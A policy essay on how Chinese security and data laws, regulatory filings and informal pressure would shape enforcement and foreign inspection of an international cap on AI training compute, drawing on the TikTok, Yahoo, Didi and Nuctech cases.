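TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law, prepared by the leading Chinese law firm Fangda Partners, conceded that the intelligence law doesn't clearly define "support, assist and cooperate", and that agencies tend not to publish their criteria for approving access. No judge or other independent body has to approve a demand beforehand. The authorities can also impose secrecy, so a user might never learn that they had taken his data.

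Fangda nevertheless argued that these duties, "properly construed", don't appear to require companies to hand over personal information. Its argument, which resembles Daum's reading of article 7, rests on the principle that officials must act according to law. But Fangda admitted that officials might interpret some of the terms differently in practice. The argument also gives companies little basis for refusing requests under article 35 of the Data Security Law, which is expressly about obtaining data.

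TikTok therefore relied mainly on geography. Its expert on Chinese law, Professor Ke Xu, distinguished a state's power to judge conduct from its power to enforce its orders. For example, China's Criminal Law covers some crimes committed abroad against China or its citizens, so a Chinese court may be able to try those crimes, but that doesn't mean Chinese police can collect the evidence abroad.

Xu then applied this to remote access. If police in Beijing ordered a ByteDance engineer to fetch a French user's messages from a server in Singapore, then on Xu's account the engineer would be acting in Singapore on the Chinese state's behalf, even without leaving his desk, and this would infringe Singapore's sovereignty. Chinese law forbids foreign authorities to collect evidence in China this way without permission, and TikTok argued that China accepts the same limit on itself. The police would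 need jurisdiction over the case and would have to follow the proper Chinese procedure, then get the data through a treaty or other arrangement with Singapore.

Xu knew of no case in which the Chinese authorities had compelled, or tried to compel, someone in China to disclose data stored abroad. Clifford Chance, which also wrote a report for TikTok, had not seen one either.

The regulator accepted TikTok's account of Chinese law without assessing the law independently. It gave that account more weight than a study of Chinese law that researchers linked to KU Leuven had prepared for the European Data Protection Board. It also accepted that Xu had addressed the risk to data held on a foreign server.

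But TikTok had asked Xu only about data stored outside China. When the engineer in Beijing opens the French user's messages, a computer in Beijing has to process them, so they are in China during that time. The police might then get them from that computer without ordering anyone to do anything in Singapore. Xu's report noted that Chinese evidence rules let investigators extract data online from computer systems inside the country.

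TikTok replied that this was not "storage", citing the Oxford and Collins dictionaries. The regulator thought the label made no difference. TikTok had not explained why Chinese security laws wouldn't apply to the data on those computers, whether the authorities could make employees help them, or whether officials could get in without the company knowing. It had therefore failed to show that the data had equivalent protection.

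TikTok also argued that the risk was hypothetical, because neither it nor its Chinese sister companies had ever received a Chinese request for European users' data. It supplied monthly internal reports from April 2021 to August 2022. The regulator confirmed that TikTok's published transparency reports from 2019 to mid-2022 recorded no requests from China, but still considered potential access a significant concern.

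The claim may well be true. As TikTok argues, Chinese police have little obvious use for the data of people who live in Europe and use an app that isn't available in China. But the claim is weak evidence about the police's powers, and a company can't report access it never noticed. TikTok had also damaged its credibility. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reports that TikTok disclosed in 2025 that it had stored some European data on servers in China, after telling the regulator otherwise. The decision dealt only with remote access, not with that storage.

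The regulator fined TikTok €530 million. According to Bateman's *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, €45 million of this was for a 2021 privacy policy that didn't name China as a destination, which leaves €485 million for the transfers. The regulator also ordered TikTok to bring its processing into line with the GDPR within six months or suspend the transfers.

TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 the Irish High Court put the suspension on hold. The Supreme Court left the hold in place in April 2026, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster. At the High Court hearing in March, TikTok's barrister called the regulator's concerns about Chinese law "misplaced", according to *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court* (The Irish Times, 2026).

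Mr Justice Rory Mulcahy gave his main judgment on 3 June 2026. *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a briefing by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that he upheld both findings against TikTok, on the transfers and on the privacy policy. A company that sends data to a country has to assess that country's law adequately and be able to prove that it has done so. The regulator may reject the assessment because of a gap in it, and doesn't have to study the foreign law itself first.

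The judge also found two errors by the regulator. It had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok submitted, and it had dismissed the company's newer safeguards, known as Project Clover, without explaining why they didn't justify a different order. These errors didn't affect the findings against TikTok, but they might have affected the orders, so the judge set the orders aside and told the regulator to reconsider.

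The judgment settles very little about Chinese law. TikTok lost because its assessment had left out the data on computers in China. The court didn't have to decide whether Chinese officials may lawfully take that data, or whether Xu was right about data on foreign servers, and TikTok's liability did not depend on proof that anyone in the Chinese government had seen a European user's file. The case therefore doesn't prove that Chinese companies must hand over foreign data, and the return of the transfer ban to the regulator doesn't confirm TikTok's view of Chinese law.

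At the end of June the regulator's chair, Des Hogan, said it would decide whether to impose new sanctions, which TikTok could again appeal (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). Mulcahy gave a separate judgment on the fine on 30 June. Two weeks later, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the Irish court had yet to decide the appeal against the fine and that guidance from the EU's highest court was coming.

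A Chinese AI laboratory that rents chips in Malaysia would raise the same legal question. If Xu is right, Chinese police can't make its staff in Hangzhou download the training logs from the Malaysian server, and should ask Malaysia for them instead. But once an engineer in Hangzhou opens the logs to check on a training run, there is a copy on a computer in China, and Xu's argument no longer clearly protects that copy.

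### How companies have responded in practice

China publishes no statistics on how often the police or state security agencies demand data, how often companies object, or what happens to those that do. Some foreign companies publish their own counts. LinkedIn's reports, which TikTok cited to the Irish regulator, show 15 requests from the Chinese authorities since 2018, of which LinkedIn refused 7. So refusal is possible, at least for an American company that does little business in China. But 15 requests is a very small number for a country of China's size, and a company may not be allowed to include secret requests in its count.

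The best-documented demand from state security dates from 2004. That April, Shi Tao, a journalist in Hunan province, used a Yahoo account to send an overseas website his notes on a Party instruction about the coming anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Two days later, the Beijing State Security Bureau gave Yahoo's Beijing office a written notice asking for the account's registration details, log-in records and some of its emails. Yahoo complied. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets to foreigners, and he served more than eight.

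Yahoo said that it had to obey local law and that its employees could face criminal penalties if it didn't. It told the US Congress in 2006 that it hadn't known what the investigation was about. In 2007 the Dui Hua Foundation, an American human rights group, published the notice, which named the suspected offence. The notice was short and no judge had signed it, but Yahoo does not seem to have contested it. Yahoo's chief executive apologised to Shi's family, and the company settled their lawsuit.

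Apple gave way earlier, when it decided where to keep its Chinese customers' data. In 2018, to comply with the Cybersecurity Law, it moved their iCloud accounts to a service run by a company that the Guizhou provincial government owns. It also stored the encryption keys in China. The New York Times reported in 2021 that this let the authorities demand data from the Guizhou company instead of from Apple. American law restricts what Apple may give foreign police. Apple said that it still controlled the keys and had never compromised its users' security, and the newspaper found no proof that the government had used the arrangement to access the data.

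The newspaper also compared Apple's transparency reports. Apple said that before mid-2017 it had never given the Chinese authorities the contents of an iCloud account and had challenged 42 requests. In the next three years, it provided contents in nine cases and challenged only three requests. These numbers are small, and the kind of request may have changed, but the difference suggests that a company is less able to refuse once the data is in China.

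Chinese companies have sometimes held out for longer, especially when regulators wanted something commercially valuable. In 2018 the central bank backed a new credit-scoring company, Baihang, and made affiliates of Ant and Tencent shareholders in it. Both groups had detailed records of how hundreds of millions of people borrow and spend. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that they were refusing to give Baihang their customers' loan data because they didn't want rivals to see it. Baihang went without this data for years, and nobody was imprisoned for the refusal.

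Their resistance did not last. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to start. Their reasons included the risks in Ant's lending business and a speech in which its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators. By September 2021 Ant's main consumer credit service was sending data to the central bank's credit database. Ant was in no position to bargain after the failed listing, though it is hard to say how much that contributed to the data sharing.

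Alibaba Cloud got into trouble without refusing anything. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software, as security researchers normally do. The industry ministry heard about the flaw from others about two weeks later and then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats. New rules required companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days, but Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, so it isn't clear that the company had broken them. The suspension did the company little harm, but other companies could easily see what the ministry wanted.

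The ride-hailing company Didi faced far harsher consequences. According to the Wall Street Journal, the Cyberspace Administration had suggested that Didi postpone its New York listing and check its network security first. Didi had no formal order to stop and went ahead on 30 June 2021. Two days later the regulator opened a cybersecurity review, and within the week it had Chinese app stores remove Didi's app. Seven agencies, including the police and state security ministries, then sent officials into the company's offices.

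In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for illegally collecting and handling personal data. It also accused the company of defying regulators' explicit instructions while pretending to obey. Didi had already left the New York Stock Exchange by then. The fine came under different provisions from those on refusing to help the police, and was about 16,000 times the 500,000 yuan a company can be fined for such a refusal.

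All of these Chinese companies were dealing with civilian regulators. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese technology company openly refusing the state security organs, although secrecy rules would probably hide one. The cases involving regulators show that large companies will risk some conflict with the state over valuable data, and that they sometimes misjudge how much an agency cares. Their models and training methods would be at least as valuable to them as that data.

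### Pressure outside these laws

Ant and Didi had more to lose from a failed listing or an app's removal from app stores than from any fine for refusing to cooperate. Most technology companies also need permits to stay in business. A chatbot for the Chinese public, for example, generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. An official who wants something else from the company can delay a permit without saying why, and the company would find that much harder to challenge than a written order.

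City and provincial governments can also put pressure on a company, because they help decide who gets the land, electricity and subsidies that a company with a large data centre needs. The national statutes don't regulate the favours a mayor might ask for in return.

The state also owns small stakes in some companies, known as "golden shares" because they carry more influence than their size suggests. In 2021 a state-backed firm, whose backers include a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. An Alibaba media subsidiary sold a similar stake in 2023. A director appointed this way can see internal papers and object to decisions without the state having to use its security laws. These stakes have mostly been in companies that publish news and video, so they seem aimed more at content than at research.

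Party committees are more common, and their influence is harder to judge. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate, and most large technology companies have one. Critics see the committees as a direct channel from the Party to management. *Huawei: Critically assessing the 5G ban and commonly cited risks*, hosted by the University of Technology Sydney, argues instead that private companies, including Huawei, have largely co-opted the committees for their own commercial purposes. It adds that the number of private firms with a committee fell by some 400,000, or 21%, between 2017 and 2019. This counts against the idea that the committees run these companies. But the total includes a great many small firms, and a committee that spends most of its time on staff events can still pass on an instruction from the Party.

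Exit bans target individuals. The Counter-Espionage Law provides for them, and China's exit and entry law also lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case or if a court wants them to stay for an unresolved civil case. People often learn of a ban only at the airport. Officials can also get much the same result by advising people not to travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had advised leading Chinese AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they might reveal confidential information about the country's progress.

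## Would these powers help China make its own companies keep an AI agreement?

These powers would probably help, provided the government wanted its companies to comply and knew where to look. Chinese officials already have most of the search powers they would need to investigate a violation by a company, and large companies rarely resist for long once Beijing insists. Finding the violation would be harder. Regulators know a lot about companies' public chatbots, but no national rule clearly requires companies to tell them about large training runs.

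### Why enforcement might be easier in China

Before China sent a declaration to its treaty partners, its government would have to check the companies' reports. The police and the state security organs could do much of this with their existing powers over a company's records and premises. If a laboratory's logs didn't match its report, officers could return for more evidence and question its staff one by one. A company that had cheated would then need its employees' accounts to agree.

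The legal power to halt a training run is less clear, since none of the main security and data laws mentions such a power. But a laboratory would probably obey a ministry that told it to stop, given what happened to Ant and Didi.

The American government would start with fewer such powers. Asia Society describes American powers to monitor and evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones) or control their release as practically non-existent. The government's main testing centre, CAISI, relies on voluntary arrangements with the laboratories. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give officials up to 30 days' access before a release, but doesn't oblige them to. Congress could, however, pass a law to implement an agreement.

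The closest Chinese precedent is probably the ban on Bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, fills warehouses with specialised chips. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from over 40% in the spring of 2021, when the crackdown began, to almost nothing in July. By September their estimate was back up to about a fifth, and they suspected that miners were operating secretly and using foreign internet addresses to hide their location. Beijing could evidently close the big, visible sites within weeks, but many smaller ones seem to have escaped. Large AI training runs are harder to spread across small sites than mining because the chips need fast connections to each other.

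*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for national AI regulators that are independent of politicians. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how the proposal would fare in Chinese politics, argues that China has no such regulators and is unlikely to get them. Their absence would be a serious weakness if the leadership itself wanted to cheat. But a regulator dealing with a cheating company mostly needs the leadership's support, and the essay acknowledges that central control could be an advantage. It cites China's civilian nuclear regulators, which operate within Party-led ministries and have done well by most accounts.

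### What regulators learn from filings

Civilian regulators get much of their information about AI companies from filings. The algorithm registry began with 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app shows its users. A later regulation on synthetic media such as deepfakes extended it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank.

In 2023 seven agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translation in AGORA, 2023). Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The draft would have required an assessment before any generative AI service opened to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, companies now file the algorithm with the central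 Cyberspace Administration and the generative AI service with its provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the second kind of filing, and another 955 applications that call an already filed model had registered with local offices, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Gradient Flow's *Inside China’s AI Registry* (2025) used a spreadsheet compiled by the consultancy Trivium to count the entries in the larger algorithm registry, which held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies in April 2025.

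The Cyberspace Administration can use these lists to identify almost every Chinese company that offers its own model to the public in China. An AI agreement would concern only a few of them, since most entries are ordinary products and very few companies could afford a training run near the frontier.

Regulators could also use the assessments to ask new questions. The talk *AI Policy in China*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that regulators could ask developers to test whether a model helps with biological weapons and to include the results in their self-assessments. A question about training compute would be easier for a company to answer, though it might not answer honestly. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a national standard for generative AI services,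 amid "cutthroat competition" and constant releases of new models.

Article 19 of the 2023 measures lets officials check some of the answers. When a regulator inspects a service, the provider must explain its training data and how its algorithms work, and give the necessary technical and data support. In the Chinese text, the explanation must cover the training data's *scale* (规模), a word the English translation renders as "models".

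Scale matters because inspectors can estimate training compute from it. A common rule of thumb is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights that the model uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in training. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens needed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that comes to some 8.3 million chip-hours, or five weeks on 10,000 chips. An inspector could compare this figure with the data centre's logs. The estimate leaves out failed runs and much of the later training by trial and error, so a company could use far more compute than its data suggest.

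So far regulators have used their powers mainly to control content. The first stage of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The Cyberspace Administration can therefore act against thousands of companies at once. But "safety" in practice means security and information control, according to contacts close to the regulators cited in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). That may be starting to change. In September *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that the AI regulator had flagged the risk of losing control of AI systems.

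### Training that no filing covers

Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train its strongest model and use it internally, for example to write code or help with research, without filing it. The measures also don't cover services sold only to foreign customers. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad.

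Timing is a problem even for public models. A company files a service before launch, but after the main training run is over. Newer rules also apply only at launch or later. Providers of AI companions, for example, need a security assessment when they launch, make major technical changes, or reach 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users, according to a University of Cologne blog. A regulator who waited for any of these events could punish a company for breaking a training limit, but couldn't prevent the violation.

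The exemption applies only to the 2023 measures, so it doesn't protect an internal model from a police demand under the Data Security Law. But the police would first need some reason to ask. The state might find one through its investments. According to Graylin and colleagues, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments are seeking shares in other start-ups. A state shareholder may well hear about a large training budget, but it also stands to profit from the model, so it might not want to tell the regulator.

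### What the state knows about chips

Records of chips and electricity could help fill this gap, because a company needs both to train an AI model. The government plans much of the country's computing infrastructure. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026) describes a national computing network and the "East Data, West Computing" programme, which steers data centres towards inland regions with cheaper land and power. The industry ministry counted 788 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025 (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second). It has also been connecting provincial computing platforms to a national one.

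Officials can also learn about data centres from their electricity use. Under the planning agency's 2023 rules, a new investment project generally needs an energy review if it will use 5 million kilowatt-hours or more a year. About 400 modern chips running all year would use that much, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. A new site big enough for serious training should therefore appear in government files before it opens. A company that installs chips in an existing data centre might not need a new review, but the power company would still see the load rise.

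Some cities also learn what chips companies rent. Shanghai subsidises firms that rent chips from unrelated suppliers to develop large models. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) lets these firms claim the subsidy themselves or through a supplier on the city's computing platform. To pay the claims, officials presumably need to see what each firm rented and for how long. A company that wanted to hide a run could avoid this disclosure by not applying.

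From these records together, the state can probably work out the location and rough size of most large data centres. The records fall far short of a national register of chips, and there is no public sign that any ministry collects logs of what the chips compute.

Officials have meanwhile been telling companies which chips to buy. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export controls. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. In January 2026, according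 to Reuters, customs officials blocked Nvidia's more powerful H200, and the government then approved a first batch for a few large internet companies.

Most of these accounts come from unnamed sources, because Beijing gave the instructions privately. If they are accurate, the government can make its biggest technology companies go without equipment they badly want, and can decide company by company who gets it. That would be good evidence that the companies would also obey a limit on training. But a purchase is easier to police than a training run, because it involves a foreign seller, a customs declaration and a physical shipment, while a company can carry out a forbidden training run on chips it already owns.

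The instructions also cover only chips that enter China. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues in July 2026 that the country's frontier training still relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which companies use through partners abroad. If so, some of the training runs that matter most to an agreement happen in foreign data centres that Chinese police can't enter. Beijing could still question the engineers in China who start the runs and read the results.

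### What the planned AI law might add

China has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in 2025 in favour of adding AI clauses to existing laws, according to Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

The government has since revived the plan. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up a comprehensive AI law and legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, and would set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. The plans for computing power and whole-life-cycle standards are the most relevant to an agreement. A whole-life-cycle standard could apply from training onward, before there is any public service, and so cover the models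 that article 2 exempts. But these are still plans, and laws about computing power could just as easily be about building more of it.

China has no official draft of an AI law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, but scholars have written several. *AI Policy in China* describes two early ones, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and from a group led by the law professor Zhang Linghan, and says that both have provisions relevant to frontier safety. A group at Nanjing University added a third in 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. These drafts show that the idea of regulating extreme risks is respectable among Chinese lawyers, but they don't bind the legislature.

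The promised comprehensive law may be mild. Angela Zhang (2024), then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, argued that China's AI rules had given the public little protection and had mainly signalled support for the industry. She thought this leniency could help Chinese firms for a while but risked letting the technology outpace regulators and cause accidents. The government could keep its promise without regulating how companies train models internally.

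To support a training limit, the law would have to make companies report large training runs before they start, let a named regulator inspect those runs, and allow that regulator to use the inspection results for the agreement.

### Following a training cap from Beijing to a data centre

Suppose China has signed an agreement that no company may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. At the chip speed assumed above, a data centre with 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about a month.

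China would first have to put one agency in charge, and several have a claim. The Cyberspace Administration has the filings, the industry ministry has information on the data centres, the planning agency reviews their energy use, and the police have the strongest search powers of the four. If they didn't share their records, nobody could notice that a site was using far more electricity than its declaration would suggest. Asia Society found that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator", and that the agencies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. The Party leadership could name a lead agency, but that agency would still have to find the experts.

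The lead agency would then have to write the rule, but article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law limits the reuse of information from cybersecurity work. The 2023 generative AI measures cite that law as one of their legal bases, so a company could argue that article 32 also covers what it disclosed in its AI filings. A ministry can't waive the article by itself, but it could collect new information under another power. It would be cleaner for the legislature to say, in the AI law or in its decision approving the agreement, that officials may use inspection records to enforce the cap and to prepare China's declaration.

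The cap would also need to count all the computation that went into a model, including any earlier model it started from. Otherwise, a laboratory could stop a run just below 10²⁵ operations, save the model and continue a month later under a new project name.

Beijing would pass the order to provinces and cities, which do much of the everyday enforcement. Graylin and colleagues report that China assesses its regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An official who reports a successful local laboratory for a violation risks doing worse on several of these measures. *Local detours* compares this with the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect their industries. These problems eased when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

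Officials in one Chinese city hid a large computing operation from Beijing for years. Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of Fuzhou, in Jiangxi province, supported a Bitcoin mining company between 2017 and 2021. According to Chinese state media, he had officials falsify statistics and reclassify the company's electricity use to hide the mining, which used about a tenth of the city's power. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power, which shows how severely Beijing can punish such an official. Central teams could probably watch the handful of leading AI laboratories directly, but they would struggle to visit every data centre with a few thousand chips and would have to rely on local officials for many of those.

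The company itself would have to declare its training runs truthfully. *Local detours* describes a hypothetical laboratory that trains several smaller models on local and grey-market chips, gets each of them past an audit and then merges them into a much stronger one. It isn't clear that merging would work, since separately trained models may be worth much less than one large run. Mislabelling a training run as customer traffic would be simpler. The essay argues that Chinese laboratories would be more willing than others to take such risks, because competition is fierce and internal oversight is weak. It gives examples from other parts of the technology industry but no direct evidence about AI laboratories.

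At the data centre, inspectors would count the chips and compare the logs with the declared runs. This requires people who understand how a large cluster works, and most of them work for the companies under inspection or their competitors. China has testing institutes, and AI Safety in China reports that a major state-backed one has added frontier risks to its tests. But testing a finished model's behaviour takes different skills from reconstructing its training. The agency could borrow engineers from a rival laboratory, but that would worry the company whose logs they were reading.

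The inspectors would also miss chips that nobody had declared. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 of them in one place could reach the cap in about five months. American export controls make these sales illegal, but the Chinese buyers haven't necessarily broken any Chinese law, so the police have had little reason to look for the chips. Even a company that meant to respect the cap might hide smuggled chips, because if Washington learned of its declaration, the company could expose its suppliers and face sanctions. An agreement might need an amnesty for chips that companies declare by a certain date.

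The current penalties would hardly matter to a company caught doing a forbidden run. The run in this example takes about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost around $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The maximum fine for refusing to help the police is about 0.5% of that. The 2023 measures let regulators suspend a service, but this wouldn't affect a model used only inside the company. Until a new law set heavier penalties, Beijing would have to rely on the pressures that already make companies careful, such as its control over their permits, electricity and access to foreign chips.

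## Can foreign inspectors get the same access?

Foreign inspectors have no right to enter a Chinese data centre or read its records. China's security and data laws give powers of access to Chinese agencies, and some of these laws punish a company that opens its files to a foreign authority without permission. Beijing can give that permission, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention it has let international inspectors into chemical plants since the 1990s. To do the same for AI, it would have to deal with its rules on data, state secrets and espionage, and possibly new export controls.

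### Giving data to a foreign authority

Article 36 of the Data Security Law is the most direct obstacle. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in the country to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body unless the "competent authorities" approve. Those authorities handle foreign requests under Chinese law and China's treaties and agreements, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. The rule covers any data, secret or not, including a simple list of chips.

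A company that gives data to a foreign body without approval risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and regulators can revoke the company's business licence. The National People's Congress set these fines higher than those for refusing the Chinese police. A laboratory's lawyers would therefore tell it to turn foreign inspectors away until it had Beijing's written approval.

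Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law (2021) applies the same rule to personal information. Training logs often record which engineer started each job, and a staff list consists entirely of personal information. A laboratory could replace the names in its logs with numbers, but inspectors would still need real names to decide whom to interview.

Neither article covers data stored outside China. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia, inspectors could ask Malaysia for the logs on the server there. Handing over a copy stored on a computer in Hangzhou would still require Chinese approval.

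One can reasonably argue that article 36 doesn't apply to a treaty inspectorate. The law doesn't define "law enforcement body", and it isn't clear that an inspectorate would count as one, since it would report its findings to governments rather than prosecute or fine anyone. The Chinese text also refers to the bodies of a "foreign country" (外国), and an international inspectorate belongs to no single country.

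The argument is weaker for a bilateral agreement. American inspectors might well come from the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls on AI chips. If they found smuggled chips in a Chinese laboratory, the department could use what they learned against the suppliers, and Chinese officials could fairly call that law enforcement.

Even if article 36 didn't apply, article 31 of the same law would still restrict the export of important data to anyone, with fines of up to 10 million yuan. Companies generally need a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before they export such data. That can take 45 working days after the agency accepts the application, which is too long for inspections at two days' notice. Since March 2024, however, companies haven't needed an assessment for data that no authority has identified as important, which may include many training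 logs.

Much also depends on whether an inspection counts as exporting data. The Cyberspace Administration treats data as exported if someone abroad can view it remotely. An inspector who emails a log to headquarters abroad is clearly exporting it, but one who reads the log on a screen in the data centre and reports only that the laboratory stayed below the limit may not be exporting any data.

### State secrets and espionage

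A private laboratory's training logs are not state secrets by default. Under the State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, an authorised body must first classify them through a set procedure. But the law's categories of secrets include science and technology, and a laboratory that works for the armed forces or a ministry probably holds some classified files. Nobody may take such files out of China without official approval.

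An engineer may not know what is secret. Under article 38 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the secrecy authorities can decide during an investigation whether particular information was a state secret or "intelligence". An engineer who answered an inspector's question in good faith could therefore learn months later that the information was secret.

The 2023 definition of espionage also covers unclassified data related to national security or interests. In the National People's Congress translation, it applies to foreign organisations, and people they fund, if they illegally obtain or provide such data. An inspectorate is a foreign organisation that pays people to collect data about a technology both governments consider important to their security. Its inspectors would be safe doing work the agreement authorised, because they would have a lawful basis for it. But if they asked about anything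 else, Chinese officials could accuse them of spying.

Under article 34, the ministry of state security can also have the border authorities refuse entry to a foreigner who "may" endanger national security. It doesn't have to show that the person has done anything. Without a treaty rule on visas, China could use this power to keep out an inspector it disliked.

Local staff and sources would run greater risks than foreign inspectors, because China could imprison its own citizens where it might only expel a foreigner. An inspectorate would probably hire Chinese interpreters and technicians, and might hear from whistleblowers inside laboratories. In March 2023, before the revised law took effect, the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its five Chinese employees. They released the last of them two years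 later. The government accused Mintz of illegal business operations, not spying, but other foreign firms could see that it was the local staff who were detained.

### The Nuctech case

The fullest test of these data rules came from a European investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of airport and other security scanners. Its ultimate parent, Tsinghua Tongfang, is listed in Shanghai. In April 2024, officials from the European Commission, the EU's executive, arrived unannounced at Nuctech's subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands because they suspected that Chinese subsidies were giving the company an unfair advantage in Europe. It was the Commission's first such raid under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets it investigate support from governments outside the EU.

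The officials asked the subsidiaries to preserve and open the mailboxes of certain employees, who were Chinese citizens. The employees used these accounts in Europe, but the emails were on servers in China that a Chinese parent company managed. Nuctech refused, citing the Data Security Law and other rules, according to *China hits back in EU subsidy probe dispute* (Yang, 2026) in the state-run China Daily. *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, lists those rules as articles 31 and 36 of the Data Security Law, the matching approval rule for personal information, and article 28 of the State Secrets Law.

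The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision (case T-284/24) and to suspend the demand for the mailboxes in the meantime. On 12 August 2024 the court's president refused the suspension. He found that they hadn't shown that they couldn't reach the emails, since laptops in their European offices were connected to the Chinese servers. He found that they also hadn't explained why Chinese law would stop them, as EU companies, from answering.

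Nuctech had also warned of penalties in China. The president treated the fines as a financial loss, which justifies a suspension only if it threatens a company's survival. The criminal provisions applied only to disclosing the data without Chinese authorisation, which Nuctech hadn't requested. He also criticised the subsidiaries for not suggesting a lawful way to provide the information.

Nuctech never asked Chinese officials for approval, so its refusal is poor evidence of how they respond to such requests. It does show that a company may prefer a legal fight in Europe to raising the matter with its own government.

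The order also had a broader basis. According to *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies*, by Batchelor, Junck and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, the president reasoned that the EU may demand information stored elsewhere about conduct with immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in Europe. Otherwise companies could escape EU law by moving their files. But the paper notes that this was an interim ruling and that the request had already failed on other grounds. The order also leaves open whether a subsidiary must obtain data that it can't technically reach from Europe.

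Nuctech appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whose vice-president rejected the appeal on 21 March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the main reason was again that the companies hadn't proved serious and irreparable harm. The Commission moved to an in-depth investigation in December 2025.

The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. By then the argument was about 21 mailboxes, according to *Nuctech’s IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026). Nuctech's lawyers argued that the Commission was interfering with a company's freedom to organise its own computer systems. The Commission answered that companies active in Europe must follow European rules. The court hadn't ruled by mid-June and appears not to have ruled by early December.

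### Beijing's blocking regulation

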